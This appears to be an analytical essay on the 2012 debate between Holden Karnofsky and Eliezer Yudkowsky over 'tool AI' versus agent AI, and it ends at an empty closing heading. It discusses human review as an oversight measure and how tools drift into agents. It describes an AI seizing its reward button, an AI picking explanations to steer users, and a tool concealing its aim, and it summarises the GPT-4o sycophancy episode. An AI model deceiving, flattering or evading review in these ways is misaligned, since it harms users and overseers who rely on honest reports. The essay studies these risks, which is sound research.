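# Yudkowsky's 2012 Reply to Holden Karnofsky on Tool AI

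## What did Karnofsky mean by a tool AI?

Holden Karnofsky used the term "tool AI" for a system that works out which action would best serve a stated aim and shows the result to a person, who decides what to do. An agent AI makes the same calculation but carries out the action itself. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used this distinction in May 2012 to criticise the Singularity Institute (SI), a small organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of SI's founders, replied that a tool AI stops sounding safe once someone tries to specify one.

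SI was outside the fields GiveWell usually covered, such as international aid, but by June 2010 readers had asked several times for its view on donating to SI, as GiveWell wrote in *Singularity Summit* (2010). Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky had founded SI in 2000, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. SI took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in January 2013. Singularity University had taken over SI's conference, and SI agreed to change its name to prevent confusion between the two organizations, as MIRI (2013) explained.

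Karnofsky set out SI's reasoning, as he understood it, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, which he posted on the discussion site LessWrong on 11 May 2012. In the next 20 to 100 years, the argument goes, somebody may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and it will act to reach the outcomes with the highest numbers. People will not be able to stop it. The things humans value are a tiny part of what such a rule could favour, so a carelessly chosen rule would mean disaster, and somebody has to learn beforehand how to write a good one. SI called an AI with a good rule "Friendly" and the knowledge needed to build it "Friendliness theory". Karnofsky questioned the assumption that an AGI would act on a utility function at all,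 which comes early in the argument.

### The exchange with Jaan Tallinn

Karnofsky had worked out his alternative a year earlier, in conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to SI, according to the LessWrong notice *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* (2011). Their exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) began with a phone call on 10 May, which Dario Amodei, later the head of the AI company Anthropic, also joined, and continued by email until 24 June. On the phone, Karnofsky said that if you can design a computer to calculate what the world will look like after different actions, you can design it to report the answer instead of acting on it. Tallinn replied that the calculating has to be safe too, because a powerful enough system might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or check an answer.

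Three days later Tallinn divided such systems into three cases. In the first, the system cannot predict the effects of changes to its own code and hardware better than its developers can, so it is not really more powerful than they are. In the second, it can, and it makes the changes. Each round makes the next one easier, leading to what SI called a hard takeoff, a jump in power too fast for people to react. In the third, the system could improve itself but refrains because some protective mechanism holds it back.

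Karnofsky did not see why anyone would need the mechanism. He was picturing something like this:

```
$prediction = prediction_function($data, $hypothetical_action);
print $prediction;
```

The first line takes a body of data and a description of something a person might do, and predicts what would happen. The second displays the prediction on a screen, and the program has no instructions to do anything else. Karnofsky thought the program would already count as an AGI if its prediction function were as good as the one humans use and ran on better hardware with more data.

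Tallinn conceded that a system might not modify itself, simply because it has no drive to. But he still worried that the arrangement is unstable, because someone could connect the predictor to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. His example was a master that repeatedly queries the predictor for which packets of data to send over the internet in order to minimise the oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere. Together, the two programs would pursue that goal with all of the predictor's skill, even though the predictor has no aim of its own and the master has no intelligence. A master could also request improvements to the predictor's code and install them, which leads back to the hard takeoff.

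Karnofsky never really disputed this. He had already called his two-line program "an enormously dangerous entity" because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, and he worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about a runaway AI. When Tallinn asked whether adding such a loop would be rather trivial, he answered "Probably though not definitely." His defence of tools relied on what their owners would choose not to do with them. Google Maps does not drive your car unless you connect it to the car, and he thought doing so was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

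### The "Google Maps AGI", line by line

On 18 May Karnofsky sent a fuller sketch in the same style of code, which he called the Google Maps AGI. It works like this:

1. `construct_utility_function` takes the user's request and turns it into a rule for scoring outcomes. Karnofsky assumed that this part understands a speaker about as well as a person does.
2. A loop goes through `$all_possible_actions`, a fixed list, one action at a time.
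3. For each action, `prediction_function` combines the action with `$data`, a fixed dataset too large for any human to process, and returns the expected outcome.
4. The scoring rule gives that outcome a number.
5. If the number beats the best so far, the program stores it along with the action.
6. When the list runs out, `report` displays the winning action, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and different conditions.

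If *A* is the list of actions, *D* the data, *f* the prediction function and *U* the scoring rule, the program finds the action *a* in *A* that maximizes *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)) and reports it. An agent would differ only in the last step, where it would carry out the action instead of reporting it.

Karnofsky argued that only the prediction function has to do anything that existing humans and computers can't. That function was the part that worried Tallinn. He explained a month later that, because they had defined the system as an AGI, the function had become "a rug" with every potential problem swept under it. Karnofsky answered that anyone comparing several plans must be able to estimate what an action would do without performing it. He said that people do this all the time, and that a computer evaluating a formula does not act on the world.

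That is a fair answer to the charge that predicting must involve acting. But it explains little about what the function contains, and Yudkowsky (2012) criticized this kind of unexplained part in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) raised a smaller problem, that it was unclear whether the function predicts what happens if people carry out the action or what happens if the program displays it. These can differ because people react to what they read.

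Tallinn and Karnofsky did not reach agreement. Tallinn put less than 10%, and probably less than 1%, on a scenario in which the first AGI is a Google Maps AGI, it has no side effects, and nobody uses it to make another kind of AGI. He guessed that Karnofsky put it above 99%, barring other catastrophes. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but perhaps close enough, and that he thought it even more likely that specialised AI would make SI's work obsolete before any AGI existed. He attributed their differences much more to philosophy and to guesses about how people would use such a system than to computer science.

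### Objection 2

Karnofsky made the argument public in a post in May 2012. His first objection was that even a carefully designed Friendly agent would probably lead to catastrophe. He put the chance above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the design, because complex plans tend to fail when nobody can test them and correct course. His second objection was that SI had overlooked a safer kind of machine.

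His example was again Google Maps. It scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. One could fit a utility function to this behaviour, as to any other, but the software isn't driven by any single quantity, and nothing in its design would lead it to deceive anyone. Karnofsky thought every application he knew of worked in essentially this way. IBM's Watson ran as an agent when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* on television, but its operators could just as easily have had it list its top candidate answers with their scores.

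He then reduced the distinction to two short sets of instructions. A tool calculates which action would maximise some parameter *P*, given its existing data, and then summarises the calculation for the user, including the action, its likely intermediate effects, and other actions that would also score well. An agent makes the same calculation and then executes the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can choose either second step, and Karnofsky held that this separation is possible in "most/all modern software".

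The 2011 code has a utility function in its first line, which seems to contradict the 2012 post's description of the tool as having no "driving" utility function. The two are consistent because the tool uses a scoring rule to rank actions but does not choose the words and maps it displays in order to raise any score. Karnofsky made this more explicit when he answered Yudkowsky in the comments on *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He wrote that a fixed algorithm prints the plan, another fixed algorithm answers questions about it, and no utility function drives either of them. Most of the safety he claimed for tools depends on the output being displayed this way. If the program instead picked its explanations for their effect on the reader, the reason for trusting them would be gone.

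### Tools and oracles

SI and its allies already had the term "oracle AI", which *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. This sounds much like a tool AI. In the 2011 phone call, Karnofsky had said that some people called his idea "Oracle AI", but by 2012 he insisted that the two were different.

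Karnofsky had come across two conceptions of an oracle. The first is an unfriendly agent in a box, with aims of its own, which its makers hope to control by force. This conception was common, and Arbital, a reference site on AI safety, notes that people sometimes treat the study of oracles and the study of boxed oracles as the same thing. The second is an oracle with a utility function that makes it "wish" to answer helpfully, and Karnofsky thought that function would probably be as hard to write as a Friendly one. Both oracles want something, but he argued that a tool has no wants and that speaking of them is a category error. A tool may misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but this is an ordinary mistake made without any intention to mislead, and a user has some hope of catching it.

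SI had published very little on the point. The closest Karnofsky found was an older essay by Yudkowsky, *Dreams of Friendliness*, which argued that even a question-answering AI needs goals to decide how to think, including what knowledge to acquire and which possible answer to choose. Karnofsky found this vague. Ordinary software also searches and selects, and it runs as a tool. Luke Muehlhauser, SI's executive director, read a draft of the post and thought the complaint about tool AI was incorrect, but granted that SI had not addressed it in clear argumentative writing.

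### Four separate claims

Objection 2 contains four claims, and some of them could be true while others are false.

- **A tool AGI is possible.** Karnofsky's ground was an intuition, in which he said he was not highly confident, that intelligence inherently involves listing possible actions and scoring them before executing any.
- **It would be far safer than an agent.** He did not say it would be safe. His summary of the argument calls tools "dangerous" and agents much more so.
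- **It should be our default picture of AGI.** Here he argued from the record: practically all software to date can run as a tool, and usually does.
- **It could make earlier Friendliness theory moot.** A tool AGI could help people think through the problem, let them inspect its reasoning, and let them test a utility function by experiment before they plugged it into an agent.

The third claim is the most open to challenge because it is a forecast about what people will build, extrapolated from route planners and quiz programs to a machine that outthinks everyone. Even if a tool were possible and safer, developers might still build something else.

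### Self-improvement, data and the race for power

Karnofsky anticipated three replies and answered them. One was that AGI will come from a program that rewrites its own code, and that this process must produce an agent. Karnofsky doubted both claims because self-improving algorithms had not yet led to many "explosions", and because a tool could improve itself for a set number of rounds and produce a new tool. He also expected the skill needed for self-improvement to arrive with AGI or after it, in which case people would already have a powerful tool to use. His reason, which he gave Tallinn in 2011, was that evolution shaped human prediction through millions of years of trial and error, which a computer could not repeat. Tallinn replied that human thinking evolved recently, and that evolution selected it for the survival of genes rather than for good reasoning. In the end, Karnofsky gave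 both possibilities a substantial probability.

Another reply was that good predictions need fresh data, and collecting data is itself a kind of action. Karnofsky's tool treats its data as fixed, except perhaps for a few simple, pre-approved ways of getting more, such as queries to a Google service. If more data would help, it displays a recommendation to gather some, with its reasons. Over time, its operators could drop particular steps of human review once experience had shown that those steps work as intended. This is sensible engineering, but it could gradually turn the tool into an agent, and Karnofsky didn't say at what point the operators should stop removing review.

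The last reply was that people will build agents anyway, to outrun their rivals. Karnofsky accepted this for the sake of argument and used it against SI. He argued that someone reckless enough to release an untested agent would not slow down to apply Friendliness theory, so the remedy would be security measures that stop people from launching such systems. This has some force as a point about the value of SI's research, but it doesn't support the claim that tools are the default. His example is also a programmer driven by "shortsighted greed", whereas ordinary businesses might prefer agents because they do the job better. Gwern Branwen later made this economic case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

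## What did Yudkowsky answer, and does the answer hold?

Yudkowsky answered in June 2012, with help from Muehlhauser and Carl Shulman, a colleague at SI. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* he took up only this one part of Karnofsky's criticism. He renamed the tool a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle" and made four points about it:

- Building a safe planning oracle would take mostly the same people and skills as building a Friendly agent.
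- Planning oracles have hidden dangers, which appear when someone tries to write the design down precisely.
- The idea is not so obvious that SI was negligent in failing to discuss it.
- Choosing between such designs is work for full-time specialists.

Only the points about hidden dangers bear directly on whether a tool AI would be safe. The rest of the reply is mostly a defence of SI, though parts of it damage Karnofsky's case.

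Yudkowsky expected the skills needed to build tools and agents to overlap, because the two would look much more alike inside than outside. Both need a model of the world and a way to find the user within it. He wrote that thinking Friendly AI researchers could only work on agents was like thinking that someone who optimises sales for an orange company couldn't do it for a banana company. Ruling out self-modification would remove only one part of the work. This seems right, since the tool and the agent in Karnofsky's own sketch share every step except the last.

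To argue that tool AI isn't an obvious idea, Yudkowsky listed people who had thought about AI for decades without arriving at it, including the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky. A commenter replied that two other researchers, Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, did consider tool AI the most likely approach. Yudkowsky also denied that software normally works by making suggestions. Computers reallocate memory and cars change the fuel mix without anyone's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He argued that people notice the few programs that need their approval and overlook the rest. This is a good answer to Karnofsky's claim that software usually runs as a tool. It doesn't address his claim that nearly all software *could* run as one, though some software would be useless that way, such as a trading program that printed its orders for approval.

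In his argument for specialists, Yudkowsky wrote that whoever decides to build a planning oracle should understand exactly what people gain by routing its plans through a human. He admitted that he hadn't made much progress on saying this precisely himself. Karnofsky's case for tools depends mostly on human review, so neither man had a worked-out account of what they were arguing about. Yudkowsky's argument was stronger when he asked how Karnofsky could put the chance of disaster with a checked Friendly AI above 90%. He argued that human values are complicated but finite, and that nobody could know in advance that a hundred experts would miss something fatal.

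### Four unexplained parts

Yudkowsky counted four components that Karnofsky's 2011 pseudocode names without explaining. He called them "magical", by which he meant only that nobody had yet said how they work:

1. something that understands what the user wants;
2. a model of the world that predicts what each action would lead to;
3. a planner that finds a good action without trying them all;
4. something that explains the chosen action to the user.

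Karnofsky had thought that only the prediction function needed to do anything new. Yudkowsky replied that "show me a plan" sounds simple because the listener's mind fills in the missing parts. A programmer has to supply them, and might end up with a program that models the user, predicts how well the user's beliefs would match reality after each possible explanation, and chooses an explanation on that basis. Karnofsky never proposed that design and later rejected it, but he hadn't yet offered an alternative.

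### The search

The pseudocode loops through all possible actions, which no real planner can do outside tiny problems. Google Maps doesn't check every route either. Yudkowsky said he would start designing it with A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard method for finding paths. A* gives each place it could go through a score

*f* = *g* + *h*,

where *g* is the cost of getting there and *h* is an estimate of the cost that remains. It always continues from the place with the lowest score, and it stops when that place is the destination. If the estimates are never too high, the route it returns is the best one. A faster variant, weighted A*, uses *f* = *g* + *w* × *h* with *w* greater than 1. This favours places that look close to the destination, so the search usually finishes sooner, but it guarantees only that the route costs at most *w* times as much as the best.

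Suppose a driver wants the shortest route from S to G. The roads from S to A and from A to G each have length 3. The road from S to B has length 6, and the road from B to G has length 1. The shortest route goes through A and has a total length of 6, while the route through B has a total length of 7.

| Place | Cost so far | Estimated cost left | Score with *w* = 1 | Score with *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
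| A | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 7 | 8 |

With *w* = 1, the search continues from A, reaches G with a total of 6 and returns that route. With *w* = 2, it continues from B, reaches G with a total of 7 and stops, because 7 is lower than A's score of 9. The map and the goal are the same both times, and the estimates are exactly right, so the program recommends a different road only because the search method changed.

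Someone who had checked the scoring rule and found it perfect would still not know what the program would recommend. In route planning, the driver might lose a little time as a result. In a general-purpose planner, two plans could score almost the same but differ enormously in something the scoring rule leaves out, and the search method would then determine which one people see. Yudkowsky showed that inspecting the goal isn't enough, though he didn't show that a search would tend to pick a harmful plan.

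He made a related point with the Rubik's Cube. Counting the moves in a proposed solution is easy, yet it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. No unaided brain finds such solutions. People found them by studying the structure of the puzzle and writing software, so to outdo humanity on problems like this, a tool would have to do original computer science and write programs of its own. This is a strong objection to Karnofsky's picture of a tool that runs a human prediction function on faster hardware. It doesn't show that the tool must rewrite itself, and Yudkowsky noted that people do all this without self-modification.

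### The report

Once the planner has an answer, it has to report that answer to people, which Yudkowsky argued is hard. He imagined asking IBM's chess computer Deep Blue why you should move a pawn, when the true answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. He also imagined a planning oracle that recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, where no human can verify that the protein will even fold as predicted. After a dozen answers that users must take on faith, he predicted, somebody would suggest scoring the reports too, so that the program selects plans people can understand.

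The difficulty is choosing how the program should score its reports. If it scores a report by how accurate the user's beliefs are afterwards, it can do well by making its own predictions come true. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from the LessWrong commenter Viliam_Bur, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that death is certain and near, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. If the program instead scores a report by how good the outcome is, it may say something false when believing it would lead the user to do what the program rates as good. If it scores a report by the user's happiness, it can score well by talking the user into taking drugs.

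OpenAI ran into a mild form of the last problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI had trained the model partly by reinforcement learning, in which a set of signals rates the model's responses and training makes highly rated ones more likely. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because people in a small trial liked it. The trial was poorly suited to catching the fault because it measured users' approval, which the training also partly rewarded. OpenAI began withdrawing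 the update on 28 April, three days after finishing its release, and conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The mechanism was weaker than the one Yudkowsky had in mind. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model calculated, for each reply, what would get a click; training had made pleasing replies more common. The result was still in the direction he predicted. But the episode also gives Karnofsky some support, because people noticed the problem and fixed it within days, which is how he expected developers to make tools safe. Flattery is fairly easy to notice, though, and a false statement that leads to a pleasant outcome might be harder to catch.

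Yudkowsky's examples also leave out answers that people can't read but can check, and so needn't take on faith. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. The checkers worked on an inert copy, so that malicious code hidden in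 the files could not interfere with them.

People knew the proof was right well before they understood it. Rubinstein (2026) reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files had passed his own checks by 21 November. His guide for human readers, then a 265-page draft, still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

So users can have good reason to trust an answer that is far beyond them. This works in mathematics because mathematicians can state the question exactly and a machine can check each step of the answer. Nobody has stated "this treatment will cure the patient" in Lean, let alone "this plan will leave people better off". Yudkowsky made much the same point about Friendly AI when he wrote that safety depends less on having a proof than on proving the right thing.

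### The exchange about AIXI

Karnofsky answered in the comments by trying to be more exact. Yudkowsky had praised Marcus Hutter as a rare AI designer who specified his system, AIXI, clearly enough to recognise that it would kill its users and seize control of its own reward button. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. It considers every program that could have produced the data it has received so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the actions that should bring the most reward according to all of them together. No real computer could run it, but Karnofsky asked what would happen if someone had a good approximation and used it as a tool:

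- **A.** Write a program that computes AIXI's best policy, then uses fixed routines to print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. The program has no means of carrying the policy out.
- **B.** Run it and study the output. If the policy looks destructive, adjust the program, for example by changing what it maximises, until the policy looks safe and desirable.
- **C.** Carry out the policy by some means other than the AIXI agent.
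- **D.** Repeat B and C until the program reliably produces good policies, and then consider automating more.

This avoids the problem of the suicidal patient, at least on paper, because the program no longer chooses its words for their effect. Yudkowsky replied that step A already fails. AIXI scores only its own sense data, a stream of incoming ones and zeros. A programmer can have it maximise any function of that stream but can't give it a goal in the outside world. If it were rewarded for a webcam image of a healthy patient, a photograph held in front of the lens would earn the same reward. Yudkowsky said that nobody could solve even a toy version of this problem, in which an AI with unlimited computing power has to make a certain pattern in a very simple simulated universe and its designers can't fix in advance how it represents that universe.

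Printing AIXI's plan in a form people can understand would also be hard. Its programs might represent the world as atoms, quantum fields or giant moving paperclips, and its policy is a list of raw outputs, so a fixed routine would have nothing recognisable to translate. Yudkowsky accepted that somebody might build a different planning oracle whose reasoning people could follow, but he expected this to be hard.

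His best objection applies to any tool, however readable. Every action has countless effects, and a report can mention only a few of them. Suppose a plan frees up a lot of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music collections. A program without information about how people value music has no basis for listing this effect. Having it report every changed file doesn't help, because the list would include its own internal files and be too long for the user to finish. To choose what to mention, the program needs a model of what people care about, which is much of what Friendliness theory was meant to work out. Fixed routines don't avoid this problem, since a program can leave out the music without any motive, simply because it lacks that model. Karnofsky's design lets users ask follow-up questions, but they have to think to ask about their music.

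Karnofsky said he had chosen AIXI only for its precision and wasn't recommending it. He wrote that the two difficulties sounded severe in the abstract, but that ordinary software overcomes them all the time. Google Maps has limited inputs and doesn't think the way he does, but it predicts real-world journeys and draws a map that shows him its reasoning. Programmers achieve this by running the software, examining it and fixing it. He asked why that should stop working for AGI.

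Yudkowsky objected to the form of the argument, which he called "reference class tennis". Each side picks its own set of past cases to compare AI with and treats it as settling the matter. The economist Robin Hanson compares AI with the farming and industrial revolutions, the inventor Ray Kurzweil compares it with the steady improvement of computer chips, and neither can persuade the other. Yudkowsky preferred to take a particular design and work out what it would do. That is reasonable, but he had made the same kind of argument himself when he cited memory allocation and fuel mixes to show what software normally does. Another commenter complained that his definition of the term made anyone who used such comparisons wrong from the start.

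Yudkowsky's more direct answer was that the interfaces Karnofsky relied on were already failing for systems that learn. The program that won Netflix's million-dollar prize for predicting film ratings blended 107 algorithms, and he thought anyone would struggle to say why it recommended a particular film. He expected that keeping parts of his own future AI understandable to its programmers might be 30% of the total difficulty, and perhaps the point where his plans would fail. Karnofsky guessed that the Netflix winners had good tools for seeing why their program did what it did, but neither man checked. Karnofsky also asked for examples of existing software where running and adjusting had failed and advance proof had been necessary. A commenter suggested cryptography and the Space Shuttle's navigation code. Another pointed out that even proven encryption schemes get broken, for example by attackers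 who work out a computer's secret keys from how long its calculations take.

Muehlhauser published SI's broader response to Karnofsky on 10 July 2012, and Karnofsky summed up the argument about tools on 1 August. He wrote that he and Yudkowsky had different intuitions about a technology whose details nobody knew, and that he saw no clear way to resolve the difference. He read the points about shared skills and full-time specialists as reasons to fund SI even if tools were the better approach, but they didn't convince him. He thought that if AGI grew out of ordinary software development, its safety would depend mostly on how careful the developers were, and it was unclear what an outside team of specialists would add. He also noted that SI's official replies had not addressed the objection that agents would be faster and more powerful than tools that wait for people.

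### Is ranking plans already dangerous?

Yudkowsky claimed less than people sometimes attribute to him. One commenter, adapting Arthur C. Clarke, summed up SI's position as the claim that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent. Yudkowsky replied that he did not believe this. He thought an advanced "tool" going wrong would look mostly like an advanced "agent" going wrong, because calling a system a tool does not fix faulty mathematics. He added that he did not mean to deny all difference in safety. In the same comment, he wrote that if Hutter designed a tool AI it would automatically kill him, just as AIXI would. The AIXI exchange doesn't support this much stronger claim, because Yudkowsky's objections there give reasons to expect a useless or misleading printout, not the designer's death.

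A related argument is that a program that ranks plans is already doing "consequentialist" search, and so contains what makes agents dangerous. The 2012 reply doesn't make this argument explicitly, but its parts appear in other texts. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* defines consequentialist reasoning as choosing an action because of the outcome it should lead to, and Karnofsky's loop fits that definition. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, the 2008 essay that Karnofsky found vague, Yudkowsky said that an oracle needs goals. He also thought any force powerful enough to steer its thinking was frightening if it didn't share human values, though he said he wasn't claiming that nobody could build an oracle. In a later dialogue, *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a speaker called John argues that the danger lies in how hard it is to search for powerful plans that don't kill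 everyone, and that people mistakenly look for it in the AI that decides and acts.

Yudkowsky's reply is right that a program can produce harmful plans without wanting anything. The program in the example overwrites the music because its search for storage found the space the music occupied. But deceiving people, or acting on the world without permission, requires more than ranking plans.

Hutter himself later helped make that case. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, rebutted the 2008 essay's argument by name. They granted that a good predictor may contain a part that directs its attention towards making accurate predictions. But to seize power, that part would have to model its choices as affecting the outside world. Its choices have only had observable effects inside the computation, up to the point where it produces an answer, so a simpler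 model that covers only those effects fits all the part's data. They also argued against Yudkowsky's 2023 remark that a system able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. A planning routine might work out which emails and payments would get computers manufactured, but no computers would be made until something sent the emails.

Cohen and Hutter were defending systems that learn to imitate people, and they considered reinforcement learners that plan over the long term a real danger. They argued partly that no human has ever taken over the world, so a program that did would be a poor imitation of one. That argument doesn't apply to Karnofsky's tool, which looks for the highest-scoring plan whether or not a person would think of it. It doesn't fully cover today's chatbots either. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues described all leading language models as reinforcement-learning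 agents with a penalty for straying too far from a model that only predicts, in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2025). The point about the emails doesn't depend on imitation, however, and it supports what Karnofsky told Tallinn in 2011, that a computer doesn't act on the world just by evaluating a formula. But it offers no protection when a person reads the plan, misses what is wrong with it, and sends the emails.

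## Why would tools turn into agents?

Even a tool that only displays plans might display a plan for turning itself into an agent. Stuart Armstrong, who had helped define oracle AI in 2012, made this argument in 2014 in *Tools want to become agents*. If you ask a tool for the best way to reach a goal with your money, energy and influence, the best plans will make good use of every resource you have, including the tool itself, which may be smarter than anyone you employ. So for almost any goal, Armstrong thought, the best plan would amount to "turn me into an agent AI with that goal".

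A less direct plan might copy the tool's software into another system as a side effect, or lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice, which would have much the same effect. Tallinn's master program needed a person to think of connecting a predictor to a goal, but in Armstrong's version the tool finds the idea through its own search.

For this to happen, the search has to cover plans that involve the tool, and its model of the world has to predict what the tool would do if someone let it act. A route planner meets neither condition. The scoring rule also has to rate the plan highly, which it might not do if it penalised the risk of releasing an agent. Finally, a person has to approve the plan. One commenter suggested telling the tool to do a finite task and stop. Armstrong replied that "suggest a plan and stop" doesn't limit what the plan contains. That is true,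 but "make me an agent" is one of the easier bad plans to spot. Armstrong added that the tool might conceal its aim, but this assumes a motive that Karnofsky's design leaves out. Even without concealment, a reviewer could miss the danger if step 40 of a long plan installs an automatic controller and this looks like ordinary engineering. Armstrong said he could certainly construct a toy case, and that the real question was how far it generalises.

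Another commenter asked how you keep people from making a tool more of an agent when each small change seems like a good idea at the time. This seems the likelier way for a tool to become an agent, because it doesn't require the tool to model itself or the reviewer to miss anything. Gwern's essay explains why the changes would seem like good ideas.

### The cost of asking a person

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes an economic argument, that agents get more done than tools, and a more ambitious one, that they are more intelligent. The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up a larger share of the total time. If human review takes a fraction *h* of the time for each decision, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast.

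Gwern's example is a trading program with a human overseer. Say each trade takes two seconds, one for the program and one for the overseer. Making the program a thousand times faster cuts the total to 1.001 seconds, so the firm still trades less than twice as fast as before. Removing the overseer then cuts it to 0.001 seconds. The better the program gets, the more its owner gains by removing the overseer, and at some point even an agent that makes slightly worse decisions is worth having.

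People also make mistakes, and Gwern's best evidence of this is "advanced chess", in which humans and programs play as teams. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Through the late 1990s and early 2000s, players below grandmaster level let the program do most of the playing and won games by choosing well among its suggestions. From around 2007, victories increasingly came from human errors that the opposing program could exploit, some as trivial as a misclick. The human contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing openings. So for some years a person choosing among a machine's suggestions did improve on the machine, much as Karnofsky imagined, but later the person became the team's weak point.

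Chess favours Gwern's argument because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Someone who reviews a program's plan for a hospital is partly checking whether the program has the right goal, and that check is still useful when the program is stronger. Review also doesn't always take half the time. If doctors spend a week deciding whether to test a drug that a program proposed, and the trial takes five years, skipping the review saves less than half a per cent of the total time. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. The forecast is therefore strongest for trading and warfare, where a rival can exploit any delay, and weaker for slow work where mistakes are serious.

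YouTube's recommender became more agent-like even though viewers still decide what to click, as they would with a tool. It had recommended videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next, and YouTube switched it to a reinforcement-learning method that accounts for the later effects of its recommendations. The work's lead author called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, and said that it could "lead the users toward a different state". The program now chooses what to display for its effect on viewers, and Karnofsky trusted tools because he thought they wouldn't do this. Gwern suspects even Google Maps of something similar, since Google presumably tests how changes to it affect usage.

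### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

Gwern's more ambitious claim is that agents will be better even at prediction and classification, because a system learns faster when it can choose what to learn from. In the simplest case, a program has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. Points below the threshold are labeled "low" and points above it "high".

- **Random labels.** If the program gets labels for *n* random points, neighbouring points are about 1/*n* apart, and the threshold could be anywhere between the last "low" and the first "high". To shrink that gap to about 0.001, it needs on the order of 1,000 labels.
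- **Chosen labels.** The program asks about 0.5. If the answer is "low", the threshold is in the upper half, so it asks about 0.75, and so on. Each answer halves the remaining interval, and after 10 answers its length is 1/1,024, just under 0.001.

In general, for an error of ε, the number of labels needed falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), a result Gwern cites from Settles (2010). A program doesn't have to be an agent in Karnofsky's sense to achieve this. "Ask about the midpoint" is a fixed procedure, and Karnofsky let his tool recommend gathering more data. Even if a person had to approve every question, approving ten questions is less work than labelling a thousand points. Approval becomes a burden when there are millions of questions, but that objection repeats the economic argument that people are slow.

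Much of Gwern's list of useful "actions" has the same problem. It includes attention (giving more weight to some parts of the input), computing for longer on hard inputs, adjusting the speed of learning, picking training examples, and searching for better network designs. A tool could do all of these before it displays anything. Large language models generally use attention, so if attention counted as agency, hardly any tools would be left to compare with agents. Gwern and Karnofsky define tools differently: Gwern's learn only from data that somebody gives them, while Karnofsky's may learn in any way, as long as a person decides what to do with the result.

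AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games. It then played against itself, where it encountered positions that never occurred in the human games and improved from professional to superhuman strength. Gwern adds that programs trained only on human games can go badly wrong against strategies so poor that no human would play them. This is good evidence for the value of learning by trial and error. But the trials took place on a simulated board, and the finished program could just display its preferred move, which would make it a tool by Karnofsky's definition.

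Self-play works for Go because programmers can simulate the game exactly. Gwern's example of a robot arm is harder to dismiss. A dataset of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so the system has to try a movement, learn from the result and try a better one. Without a good simulator, getting the data requires acting in the real world, and a system that waits for permission to act will learn more slowly.

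Gwern also gives a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can always decline to act and just answer the question. It can therefore do everything a tool can and more, so its best available score can't be lower than the tool's. Gwern adds the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

This point is about capability and gives no reason to think agents are safe. The extra options in *T* include ways to score well while doing harm, and if the best-scoring plan overwrites everyone's music, an agent carries it out before anyone can object. Gwern doesn't claim that agents are safe, and concludes only that people will be tempted to use them instead of tools.

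### Drexler and Barak

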